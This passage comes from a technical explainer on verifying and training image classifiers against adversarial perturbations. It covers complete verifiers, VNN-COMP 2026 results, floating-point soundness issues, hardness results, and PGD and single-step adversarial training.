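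α,β-CROWN now includes both methods. Since 2025 it has also had Clip-and-Verify, which tightens the limits on hidden neurons during branching and discards parts of a case that cannot contain an adversarial example. For smaller networks, as Ladner and colleagues report, it still uses a mixed-integer program like that of Tjeng and colleagues, with tighter limits from bound propagation.

### What convolution changes

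A convolutional layer computes weighted sums, so all these methods apply to it without new mathematics. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on fully connected networks, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on it with a framework for convolutional networks. Max pooling, which shrinks a map by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values, needs an extra step. Tjeng and colleagues give each of those values a switch and require exactly one switch to be 1.

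The main practical change is the number of ReLUs. The six-filter layer described earlier has 456 parameters, but it applies them at 784 positions and so has 4,704 ReLUs. The positions share weights but not on/off states, because each sees a different part of the image. The same filter can be clearly on at the edge of a wing, off in an empty sky and undecided in a patch of cloud, so the verifier has to treat these as separate ReLUs.

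Local filters also help because each neuron in this layer depends on only 75 values, while a neuron in a fully connected first layer depends on all 3,072. With weights of equal size, the fully connected neuron's range would be about 41 times as wide. However, neighbouring filter positions overlap, and two that are one pixel apart share 60 of their 75 values. The inputs to their ReLUs therefore tend to rise and fall together, and relaxing each ReLU separately does not fully capture this.

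The total number of ReLUs predicts verification time poorly. Tjeng and colleagues found that verification time is more closely linked to the number of undecided ReLUs and the number of wrong classes that the verifier could not rule out in advance. The table gives the average of each count per test image for MNIST at a budget of 0.1.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Undecided | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
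| Fully connected, two hidden layers | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | For verification | 500 | 298 | 312 |
| Small convolutional | For verification | 4,804 | 121 | 4 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Large convolutional | For verification | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |

The slowest network to verify has only 500 ReLUs, but more than half of them are undecided, and the verifier could not rule out any wrong classes in advance. This network's training targeted a different kind of bound from the one used for the convolutional networks. The large convolutional network has almost 100 times as many ReLUs and a similar number undecided, but verifying it took about a seventh of the time.

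### Why a larger budget is harder

If a first-layer ReLU's input is c for the original image, an L∞ budget of ε lets it range from c − ε × S to c + ε × S (ignoring clipping), where S is the sum of the absolute weights. The ReLU is undecided if zero lies inside this range. For a filter with 75 weights of size 0.05, S is 3.75, so the input can move by about 0.03 at 2/255 and about 0.12 at 8/255. A ReLU whose original input is 0.1 is therefore certainly on at the smaller budget but undecided at the larger one.

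Later layers start from these wider ranges, so more of their ReLUs become undecided. The bounds on each undecided ReLU also become looser. If its input ranges from −r to r, the upper line is r/2 above the true value at zero, so doubling the range doubles the error there. With a larger budget, the verifier therefore has more ReLUs to split and looser bounds in every branch.

Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of undecided ReLUs rose with the budget in each of three MNIST networks. In the small convolutional network trained for verification at a budget of 0.1, the number jumped once the budget passed 0.102. Training for a larger budget can hold the number down. Versions of this network trained for and tested at budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 averaged 121, 116, 151 and 173 undecided ReLUs. But their error rates on unaltered digits rose from 1.9% at the smallest budget to 26.1% at the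 largest.

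## How far verifiers reach and how they go wrong

Branch and bound may take impractically long, so users set a time limit for each image. The verifier may prove that the network classifies every image in the neighbourhood correctly, refute robustness by producing an adversarial example, or stop without deciding, usually because it ran out of time or memory. Tool logs often call a proof "unsat" and a refutation "sat", because the input file states the conditions for a counterexample and the verifier checks whether any image satisfies them.

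A proof is harder to check than a refutation, and the field's main competition does not yet require verifiers to output a proof that another program could check.

### The 2026 competition

That competition, VNN-COMP, gives the broadest public comparison of verifiers. For the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the main track. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a property to prove (such as robustness at one image) and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark normally total at most six hours. Each team chose one of three rented machines of equal cost. The eight highest-ranked tools all used the one with 32 virtual processor cores, 128 GB of memory and an A10G graphics processor.

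A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for an undecided problem, and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer. It therefore gains by guessing only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. Finishing before the time limit earns no bonus. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get scores in proportion to their points, so every benchmark counts equally.

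α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, ahead of PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Vibecheck is new, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues compared seven tools on 16 benchmarks and NeuralSAT and PyRAT took the next two places.

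The 2026 field also included SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that runs a PGD attack and then tries bound propagation without branching. It decided 1,551 problems, or 46%.

### Results on image classifiers

Three of the benchmarks are especially relevant to someone with a convolutional network for small colour images. Two of them use residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry a layer's output past the next few layers. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two such networks, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and 100 images for each. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but come from 100 classes. The TinyImageNet benchmark has one network with 3.6 million parameters and 200 images from 200 classes. Both benchmarks allow 100 seconds per image. The third benchmark has 60 problems from six networks that had certified training, which makes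 a network easier to verify. Its time limits average six minutes.

| Benchmark | Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 42 |
| CIFAR-100 | SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 167 |
| TinyImageNet | α,β-CROWN | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| TinyImageNet | Vibecheck | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| TinyImageNet | SuperSimple | 0 | 35 | 165 |
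| Certified training | α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Certified training | Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| Certified training | SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |

SuperSimple's attack found nearly all the counterexamples the leading tools found, so the advantage of the more elaborate methods on these benchmarks came almost entirely from the proofs they produced.

These figures are not verified accuracies, because the organisers did not use ordinary samples of test images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that simple bound propagation could prove robust, which explains SuperSimple's zeros. It kept some images with known adversarial examples (about 18% for CIFAR-100) to catch verifiers that wrongly declare them safe. Ladner and colleagues also do not state the perturbation budgets for these two 2022 benchmarks, so we can infer little from the results about how verifiers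 perform at 2/255 or 8/255.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and refuted 29. The number it decided therefore rose from 129 to 160 within a year, on the same type of machine. This may overstate the progress, because NeuralSAT's total also rose, from 112 to 137, although both competition reports list the same version of its code. If those entries are correct, much of the gain probably came from an easier selection of images or a change in the test setup.

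The number of parameters alone doesn't determine what a verifier can prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, for changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. But no tool proved any of the 45 properties of three much smaller traffic-sign networks, which use a function that jumps between −1 and 1 in place of the ReLU. At least 36 of those properties were false, so at most nine could have been proved.

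### What a timeout means

Before proposing the certified-training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of its six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These runs are a better guide than the competition scores because they cover whole test sets with a stated time limit. All six networks are convolutional and share the same basic design, CNN-7, but three have wider layers. The last column adds the timeouts to the verified accuracy to give an upper limit on robust accuracy.

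| Images and L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
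| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Verified accuracy counts every timeout as a failure. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has the lower verified accuracy, but it may still be the more robust of the two because, with 1,433 timeouts, its robust accuracy could be anywhere between 60.28% and 74.61%. The 2,994 timeouts across all six networks added up to almost 35 days of computing time.

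Timeouts are rarer at 8/255 than at 2/255, probably because the networks differ, since a larger budget makes any given network harder to verify. Training for the larger budget produces a network that is easier to verify but has about 27 percentage points lower clean accuracy. If a network has not had certified training, a verifier may prove nothing within the same time limit, as with the adversarially trained network that Melis and colleagues tested.

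A timeout alone doesn't indicate whether an adversarial example exists, because the likely answer depends on the network and on how the tester chose the images. SuperSimple left 167 CIFAR-100 problems undecided, and α,β-CROWN later proved most of these images robust. The SoundnessBench benchmark, however, contains counterexamples deliberately made hard for attacks such as PGD to find. SuperSimple found none there, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 problems.

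A CIFAR-10 verifier that times out may already have ruled out eight of the nine wrong classes it has to rule out. It could also succeed on the same image with a smaller perturbation budget, a longer time limit or a faster machine. Reports of verified accuracy should therefore state the time limit and the hardware, and list timeouts separately from refutations.

### False proofs

Even when a verification method is mathematically sound, the program that implements it may contain errors. The competition can detect and penalise a false proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample.

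One perfect score in the 2026 results is suspicious. The benchmark has 200 problems about two small vision transformers (networks without the usual stack of convolutions) on CIFAR-10 images at 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. ACT, which came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, reported proofs for all 200 and received full marks. The benchmark's designers had already removed most images with adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's score is therefore poor evidence that its result is correct, though it may be.

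A similar case from 2025 is clearer. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems as safe, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so they disagreed on at least 19. NNV still received the top score on the benchmark and no penalty. Its developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the result. When Kaulen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a slightly more lenient test for counterexamples, NNV had 19 incorrect results.

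α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result in the 2026 main track, on SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT had eight. Not every incorrect result is a false proof, since the count includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, a new tool, had 955 incorrect results, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. A practical precaution is to run a second verifier with independent code, and to test every image that either tool declares safe with a strong attack.

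### Real numbers and floating point

Even a bug-free verifier can produce a proof that does not hold for the network as a computer runs it. The proofs described so far assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a simple example: 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot store 2^24 + 1 and rounds it down to 2^24. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting 2^24 before adding 1 gives the right answer in both formats.

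This can turn a valid proof into a false assurance. Suppose that x can vary between 0.9 and 1, and that a network computes the margin

m(x) = (x + 2^24) − 2^24 − 0.5.

In exact arithmetic, the margin is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.4, so a verifier would prove the network robust. But in single precision, x + 2^24 rounds to 2^24 for every permitted x, so the computed margin is −0.5 and the deployed network would misclassify every image in the neighbourhood.

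Training is unlikely to produce such weights, but an attacker who supplies the network could choose them. Attackers may not need to tamper with the network at all. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) efficiently searches for cases where complete verifiers are unsound to construct adversarial images. The paper concludes that a verifier gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks unless it models floating-point arithmetic correctly or allows conservatively for the error. The verifier also rounds its own calculations, so a bound it reports as slightly above zero may be slightly below zero.

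For an ordinary network from a trusted source, rounding errors are usually small and matter mainly when the margin is close to zero. A user can guard against them by requiring the verifier's lower bound to exceed a small positive number instead of zero. This fails for the network above, where rounding lowers the margin by at least 0.9. The 2020 paper recommends modelling the exact arithmetic of the deployed program, or using quantised networks, which avoid floating point. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for floating-point error when it runs on an ordinary processor.

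Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found some that violated the property being checked on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two rankings, one that required the recomputed output to violate the property exactly and one that allowed a tolerance of 10^−6. α,β-CROWN ranked first in both, but NNV and another tool, nnenum, swapped fifth and sixth place.

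A tolerance creates its own problem, because it changes the question. If the rules accept an image slightly outside the neighbourhood, one verifier can correctly prove the neighbourhood safe while another earns points for a "counterexample" to the same property. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the submitted image to lie strictly within the neighbourhood. They ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and distinguished two cases:

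- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof for the same problem receives a penalty.
- If the output violates the property only when the rules allow an error of 10^−4, the tool still earns full points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise others.

The rule makes borderline results repeatable, but the reference run is still a floating-point calculation. Ladner and colleagues concede that whether a counterexample very close to the boundary counts may still depend on exactly how the network is run.

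### Why exact verification is hard

Better software will keep reducing the number of timeouts, but it probably can't eliminate them, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the network would also solve a wide range of other hard problems in polynomial time. Most researchers believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

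One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A clause such as "A or B or not C" is satisfied if at least one of its three parts is true. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact way of turning such a list into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). If p, q and r are the values of a clause's three parts, where "not C" has the value 1 − C, the network computes

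⅔ [ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(q − ½) + ReLU(r − ½)] − ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − ⅓).

If k of the three parts are true, the first term is k/3. The last term subtracts nothing when k is 0 or 1, and (k − 1)/3 when k is larger. The result is ⅓ for every satisfied clause and 0 for every other one. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum, because rounding them all to the nearer end never lowers the network's total output. With m clauses, the total reaches m/3 if some choice of inputs satisfies all of them, and otherwise stays at or below (m − 1)/3. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output ever exceeds a threshold between these two values could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

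NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many individual problems may still be easy. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### Few inputs and few layers

An attacker may be able to change only a few of an image's thousands of inputs, which raises the question of whether exact verification is easier when few inputs vary. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) studies how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ, counting the output layer.

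A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, within which the on/off pattern of its ReLUs is constant. A simple way to verify the network is to list all the regions and solve an easy problem in each. With d inputs and ℓ−1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to n^((ℓ−1)d). The two-ReLU example in the previous section, with one input and one hidden layer, had only three regions. For the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51. That is far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable patterns but still far too many to list. The formula doesn't help for a whole image, because with 3,072 inputs and one hidden layer of 4,704 ReLUs it gives about 10^11282, far more than the 2^4704 (about 10^1416) conceivable patterns.

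Froese and colleagues give strong reasons to think that no method can limit the effect of d on the running time to a separate factor, as in 2^d × n². Such a method would be much faster than enumeration. Suppose that an attacker recolours three pixels, so that nine values can change, and that the network has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Enumeration needs on the order of 1,000^9 = 10^27 steps, while a method that took 2^d × n² steps would need about 500 million. Froese and colleagues prove that, for networks with any fixed number of layers ℓ ≥ 2, deciding whether the output can be positive is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to d. W-hardness is evidence against methods of this kind, just as NP-hardness is evidence against polynomial-time methods. Limiting the number of inputs is not enough if the network can be arbitrarily deep, since the problem is then NP-hard even for a single input.

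### The refuted hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also reached the stronger conclusion that enumerating the regions is essentially optimal. For a fixed number of layers, they derived a lower bound of n^Ω(d) on the running time, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. For a fixed number of inputs, they derived a similar bound with ℓ in the exponent. Both bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT with v variables takes time exponential in v.

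Their paper is dated 3 September 2026. The following month, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables. An internal Claude model discovered the core algorithm, and the result has a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI reported a similar result from one of its internal models at about the same time.

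The lower bounds on running time are therefore no longer supported. They may still be true, since the refutation does not by itself provide a faster way to verify networks with few inputs, but they would need a new argument. Whether enumeration is essentially optimal is now an open question.

The NP-hardness and W-hardness results still hold, because their proofs translate one problem into another without using the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their implications depend on other unproved assumptions. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method only if P differs from NP. W-hardness rules out the faster kind of method only if the W classes contain problems that such methods cannot solve. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied this last assumption, so its refutation removes one argument for the assumption but does not show that the assumption is false.

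The refutation also does not make any existing verifier faster. It describes how running time grows as 3-SAT problems become arbitrarily large, and a method whose running time grows more slowly can still take longer on every problem of practical size. Using such a method for verification would also require translating a network's arithmetic into logical clauses, which could require a very large number of variables.

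### Random noise in the weights

Another hope was that the networks that are hard to verify are artificial. The 3-SAT network above has exactly matched weights, and a little random noise might destroy the structure that makes it hard. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can be very slow on specially constructed problems, but it is fast on average once random noise changes their numbers slightly.

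Soltanalian showed in July 2026 that noise gives no such guarantee for exact verification. In this model, an adversary chooses a network, and random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, then changes every weight and constant. No sound and complete verifier can run in expected polynomial time for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. This assumption is separate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation does not affect the result.

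The proof relies on a version of 3-SAT with a wide gap between the two answers. It is NP-hard to distinguish lists of m clauses that can all be satisfied at once from lists in which at most 90% can be. In the corresponding networks, the greatest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between these values is m/60 from each. The total effect of the noise on the weights also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it reaches m/60 with probability at most e^(−m/8). The noisy network therefore almost always has the same answer as the original, and verifying it exactly is just as hard.

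The networks in this proof have only one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron has at most three inputs, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth or dense connections. But these networks are worst cases chosen to be hard to verify. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or that noise could never help a particular verifier.

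## Training on worst-case perturbations

A verifier checks a finished network, whereas adversarial training changes how the network learns. It replaces the training images with versions that an attack has altered to raise the loss, so the network has to learn to classify these correctly as well.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss anywhere in its neighbourhood. Let θ stand for the weights, x for a training image, y for its true class, δ for a permitted change and L for the loss. Training then looks for the θ that minimises

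average over all (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the trainer minimises the average of the results. The network is robust at any image where the highest cross-entropy in the neighbourhood is below log 2. But computing this maximum exactly is about as hard as exact verification, and training would require computing it for 50,000 images in every epoch (one pass through the training set). Mądry and colleagues therefore estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

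### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness levels and K = 7 steps of 2 levels each. For each batch of images, the program does the following:

1. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to every brightness value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which each value would raise the loss.
3. Move every value 2 levels in that direction, however large or small its gradient is.
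4. If a value is now more than 8 levels from the original, return it to the nearest permitted value. Keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered images with respect to the weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Lines 2 to 4 amount to the formula

x_(t+1) = P(x_t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y))),

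where α is the step size, "sign" turns each gradient into +1, −1 or 0, and P is the projection in line 4 that gives PGD its name.

A colour value of 120, for example, may vary between 112 and 128. For simplicity, this example assumes that the search starts at 120 and that raising the value always raises the loss. The first four steps take it to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth takes it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128, where it stays for the last two steps. From a random start of 115, it would reach 127 after six steps and stop at 128 on the seventh. From 112, it would reach only 126, because seven steps of 2 cover 14 levels and the interval is 16 wide. Ten steps are enough to reach 128 from any start.

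### Why an imperfect attack still helps

PGD computes the loss at actual points in the neighbourhood, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst loss there. This bound can be well below the worst loss, as the earlier ReLU example shows. In that example, the margin m is 1 for changes of up to z = 0 levels, falls steadily to −1 at z = 4 and climbs back to 1 at z = 8. With two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)), so the worst loss is 1.31. From a random start of z = 1, PGD moves to 3 and then to 5, where the direction reverses, and it alternates between those two points. The margin at both is −0.5, so PGD finds an adversarial example, but with a loss of only 0.97. From a start below 0, the gradient is zero, so PGD stays where it is and finds a loss of 0.31.

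Half the starting points fail in this example, but every epoch draws a new one, so the chance of failing in ten epochs in a row is about one in a thousand.

A weight update also changes the loss at more than one point. In a linear classifier, one step of the full budget from the original image reaches the corner of the box with the highest loss, so lowering the loss there lowers the maximum over the whole box. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, extends this to curved functions. If the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, the weight gradient at that point gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, because ReLUs have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

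They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had similar losses, so it mattered little which one PGD found. Isolated higher peaks that gradients rarely lead to could still exist, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness. The CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under the 7-step attack used in training and 45.8% under 20 steps. RobustBench lists 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack for the entry from the same paper.

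### What the attack costs

An ordinary weight update needs one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Adversarial training with K PGD steps adds a forward and a backward pass for each step, so it takes about K + 1 times as long as ordinary training, or 8 times for K = 7 and 11 times for K = 10.

This slightly overstates the computation required. A full backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, but PGD needs gradients only for the image, not for the weights, which halves the work of the backward pass. An ordinary update is therefore equivalent to 3 forward passes, a PGD step to 2, and a whole adversarial update with K steps to 2K + 3. For K = 10 that is 23, or 7.7 times as much as an ordinary update. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 27 forward passes, or 9 times as much, for a ten-step recipe whose loss also uses the unaltered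 image.

Total training time is modest for a small network. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. PGD training took 6,954 seconds, a little under two hours.

### Choosing the settings

Training normally uses the same budget as testing. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well at smaller budgets, but on MNIST accuracy fell sharply just above the training budget. Training with a larger budget therefore protects against more perturbations, but that budget also allows more images that no longer show their labelled class. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also create such images, in which case the network trains on a wrong label.

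A common choice is to take ten steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this setting with a budget of 8/255 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, as do Bartoldson and colleagues. The reason to stop at ten is that the loss levels off after a few steps, while the computation keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, K.

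Plain PGD training never uses the unaltered image. A popular alternative called TRADES has two terms:

L(θ, x, y) + β × D(x, x + δ).

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, D measures how much the network's class probabilities differ between the original and the altered image, and PGD chooses δ to make that difference large. The network can fail by misclassifying the original, which the first term penalises, or by classifying it correctly but changing its answer somewhere in the neighbourhood, which the second term penalises. The number β sets the weight of the second term, and Bartoldson and colleagues use a value of 5.

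On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and an attacked accuracy of 53.08%. The Mądry network, listed with the same architecture, has 87.14% and 44.04%. The TRADES loss function may not account for all of the nine-point gain under attack. According to *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), TRADES reached its published robustness only because training stopped early.

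Adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training, because a boundary that stays some distance from every image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same digit for every image, although they were accurate after ordinary training.

Making a network larger improves its robustness much more when there are enough training images. The top networks on RobustBench are mostly WideResNets, which are residual networks with many filters per layer and names that give their depth and width. Without extra images, going from WideResNet-34-20 to the much deeper WideResNet-70-16 raised accuracy under attack from 56.82% to 57.14%. With 100 million generated images, accuracy under attack was 58.50% for an 18-layer network, 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16.

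The generated images come from programs such as diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. For their best network, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million different generated images and mixed in one real image for every seven. A network trained without real images still reached 71.7% attacked accuracy.

The quality of generated training images matters as well as their number. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million generated images into ten groups by how easily a separate network could tell them from real ones. ResNet-18 networks trained on different groups, together with the real images, differed by up to 4 percentage points in accuracy under attack, and the most realistic images gave the best results.

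Pan and Yao see a risk that, among hundreds of millions of generated images, some closely resemble the test images, which would inflate the scores. They therefore banned extra images from their own comparison.

Weight averaging is the cheapest improvement of all. After each update, the program also updates a running average of the weights:

new average = 0.9995 × old average + 0.0005 × current weights.

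The weight average mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs at a batch size of 128, and the final network uses the averaged weights. In Pan and Yao's comparison, adding averaging to PGD training increased training time by only 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 44.33% to 50.49%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%.

### Robust overfitting

Extra epochs often make a deep network worse on test images in adversarial training, though they seldom do in ordinary training. Training usually starts with a high learning rate, which controls the size of weight updates, and lowers it at set times. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports that on CIFAR-10, errors on attacked test images drop briefly after the first reduction, then rise for the rest of training. This is called robust overfitting. The network fits the adversarial versions of its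 training images ever more closely while losing robustness on new images.

In the training curves, it appears as a slowly widening gap between accuracy on attacked training images, which keeps rising, and accuracy on attacked images outside the training set, which declines. Reducing the learning rate gradually smooths the curves but doesn't prevent the decline, and the best result during training is worse than with sudden reductions.

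The usual remedy is early stopping. The trainer sets aside some training images for validation, attacks them after every epoch and keeps the weights with the highest accuracy under attack. Pan and Yao use 1,000 images and a ten-step PGD attack. With that many images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Picking the best of 100 epochs therefore tends to select one that scored well partly by chance, so the final accuracy has to be measured on the test set.

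Two other choices address the cause. A network that sees most images only once or twice, as in the largest runs with generated data, has little chance to memorise them. Softer labels may also help, since Gonçalves and colleagues cite evidence that labels giving 100% probability to one class often lead to robust overfitting.

### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

With K = 1, training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full budget, so a value of 120 goes directly to 112 or 128. This works as long as the loss keeps rising along the step, but the network is nonlinear, so the loss may stop rising partway. In the ReLU example, one step of 8 levels from z = 1 ends at z = 8 after projection, where the margin is 1 and the loss is only 0.31. Training therefore never includes the adversarial examples around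 z = 4.

Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at a large budget had no robustness to PGD. Researchers now call the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and measured 45% accuracy under ten-step PGD after one epoch and 0.5% after the next. More frequent measurements showed that the fall took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch.

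Catastrophic overfitting does not show up in the usual training curves. Over 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and the network continued to resist the FGSM attack used in training. Testing with a weak multi-step attack was just as misleading, because accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. The practical test is to attack validation images with ten or more steps after every epoch. Accuracy on this test declines slowly during robust overfitting and drops to almost zero during catastrophic overfitting.

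Pan also examined why training doesn't correct itself. On the path from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while PGD accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. Since the loss hardly changes, its gradient barely pushes the weights back towards the robust ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the problem to the attack, which explores fewer directions than PGD. The two explanations are compatible, because a loss measured in only a few directions can stay flat while robustness in the others disappears.

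*SORA* (2026) surveys the many proposed fixes, including random starts, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points based on earlier perturbations. Pan and Yao compared many of them on the same network, with three runs each. The table gives a selection, with attacked accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
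| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% | 1,824 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |

FGSM-RS-CS, LIET and NuAT are single-step methods that add further safeguards. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. However, these methods also average their weights, so they should be compared with the second row, which none of them beats on CIFAR-10. Coming within half a point in well under half the time is still a worthwhile trade-off.

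Reliability is a bigger concern. Random starts alone gave a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, consistent with two runs at about 47% and one collapsed run at about 3%. NuAT did well on CIFAR-10 but reached only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaged weights reached 26.90%.

Pan proposes resetting the current weights to the averaged weights whenever PGD accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best, because in his experiments the averaged weights stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. His single-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. With the reset, accuracy under attack averaged 50.45%, level with PGD training, and training took about half the time.

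Four runs are little evidence, and Pan notes that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The result is also sensitive to the threshold. On one run, a limit of 8 points gave a final attacked accuracy of 50.61%, while a limit of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and gave 7.94%. The reset also doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, in which the average drifts along with the weights. Someone who can spend two hours training a small network has little reason to take these risks.

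### How far attacked accuracy has risen

These figures from RobustBench are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Year | Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
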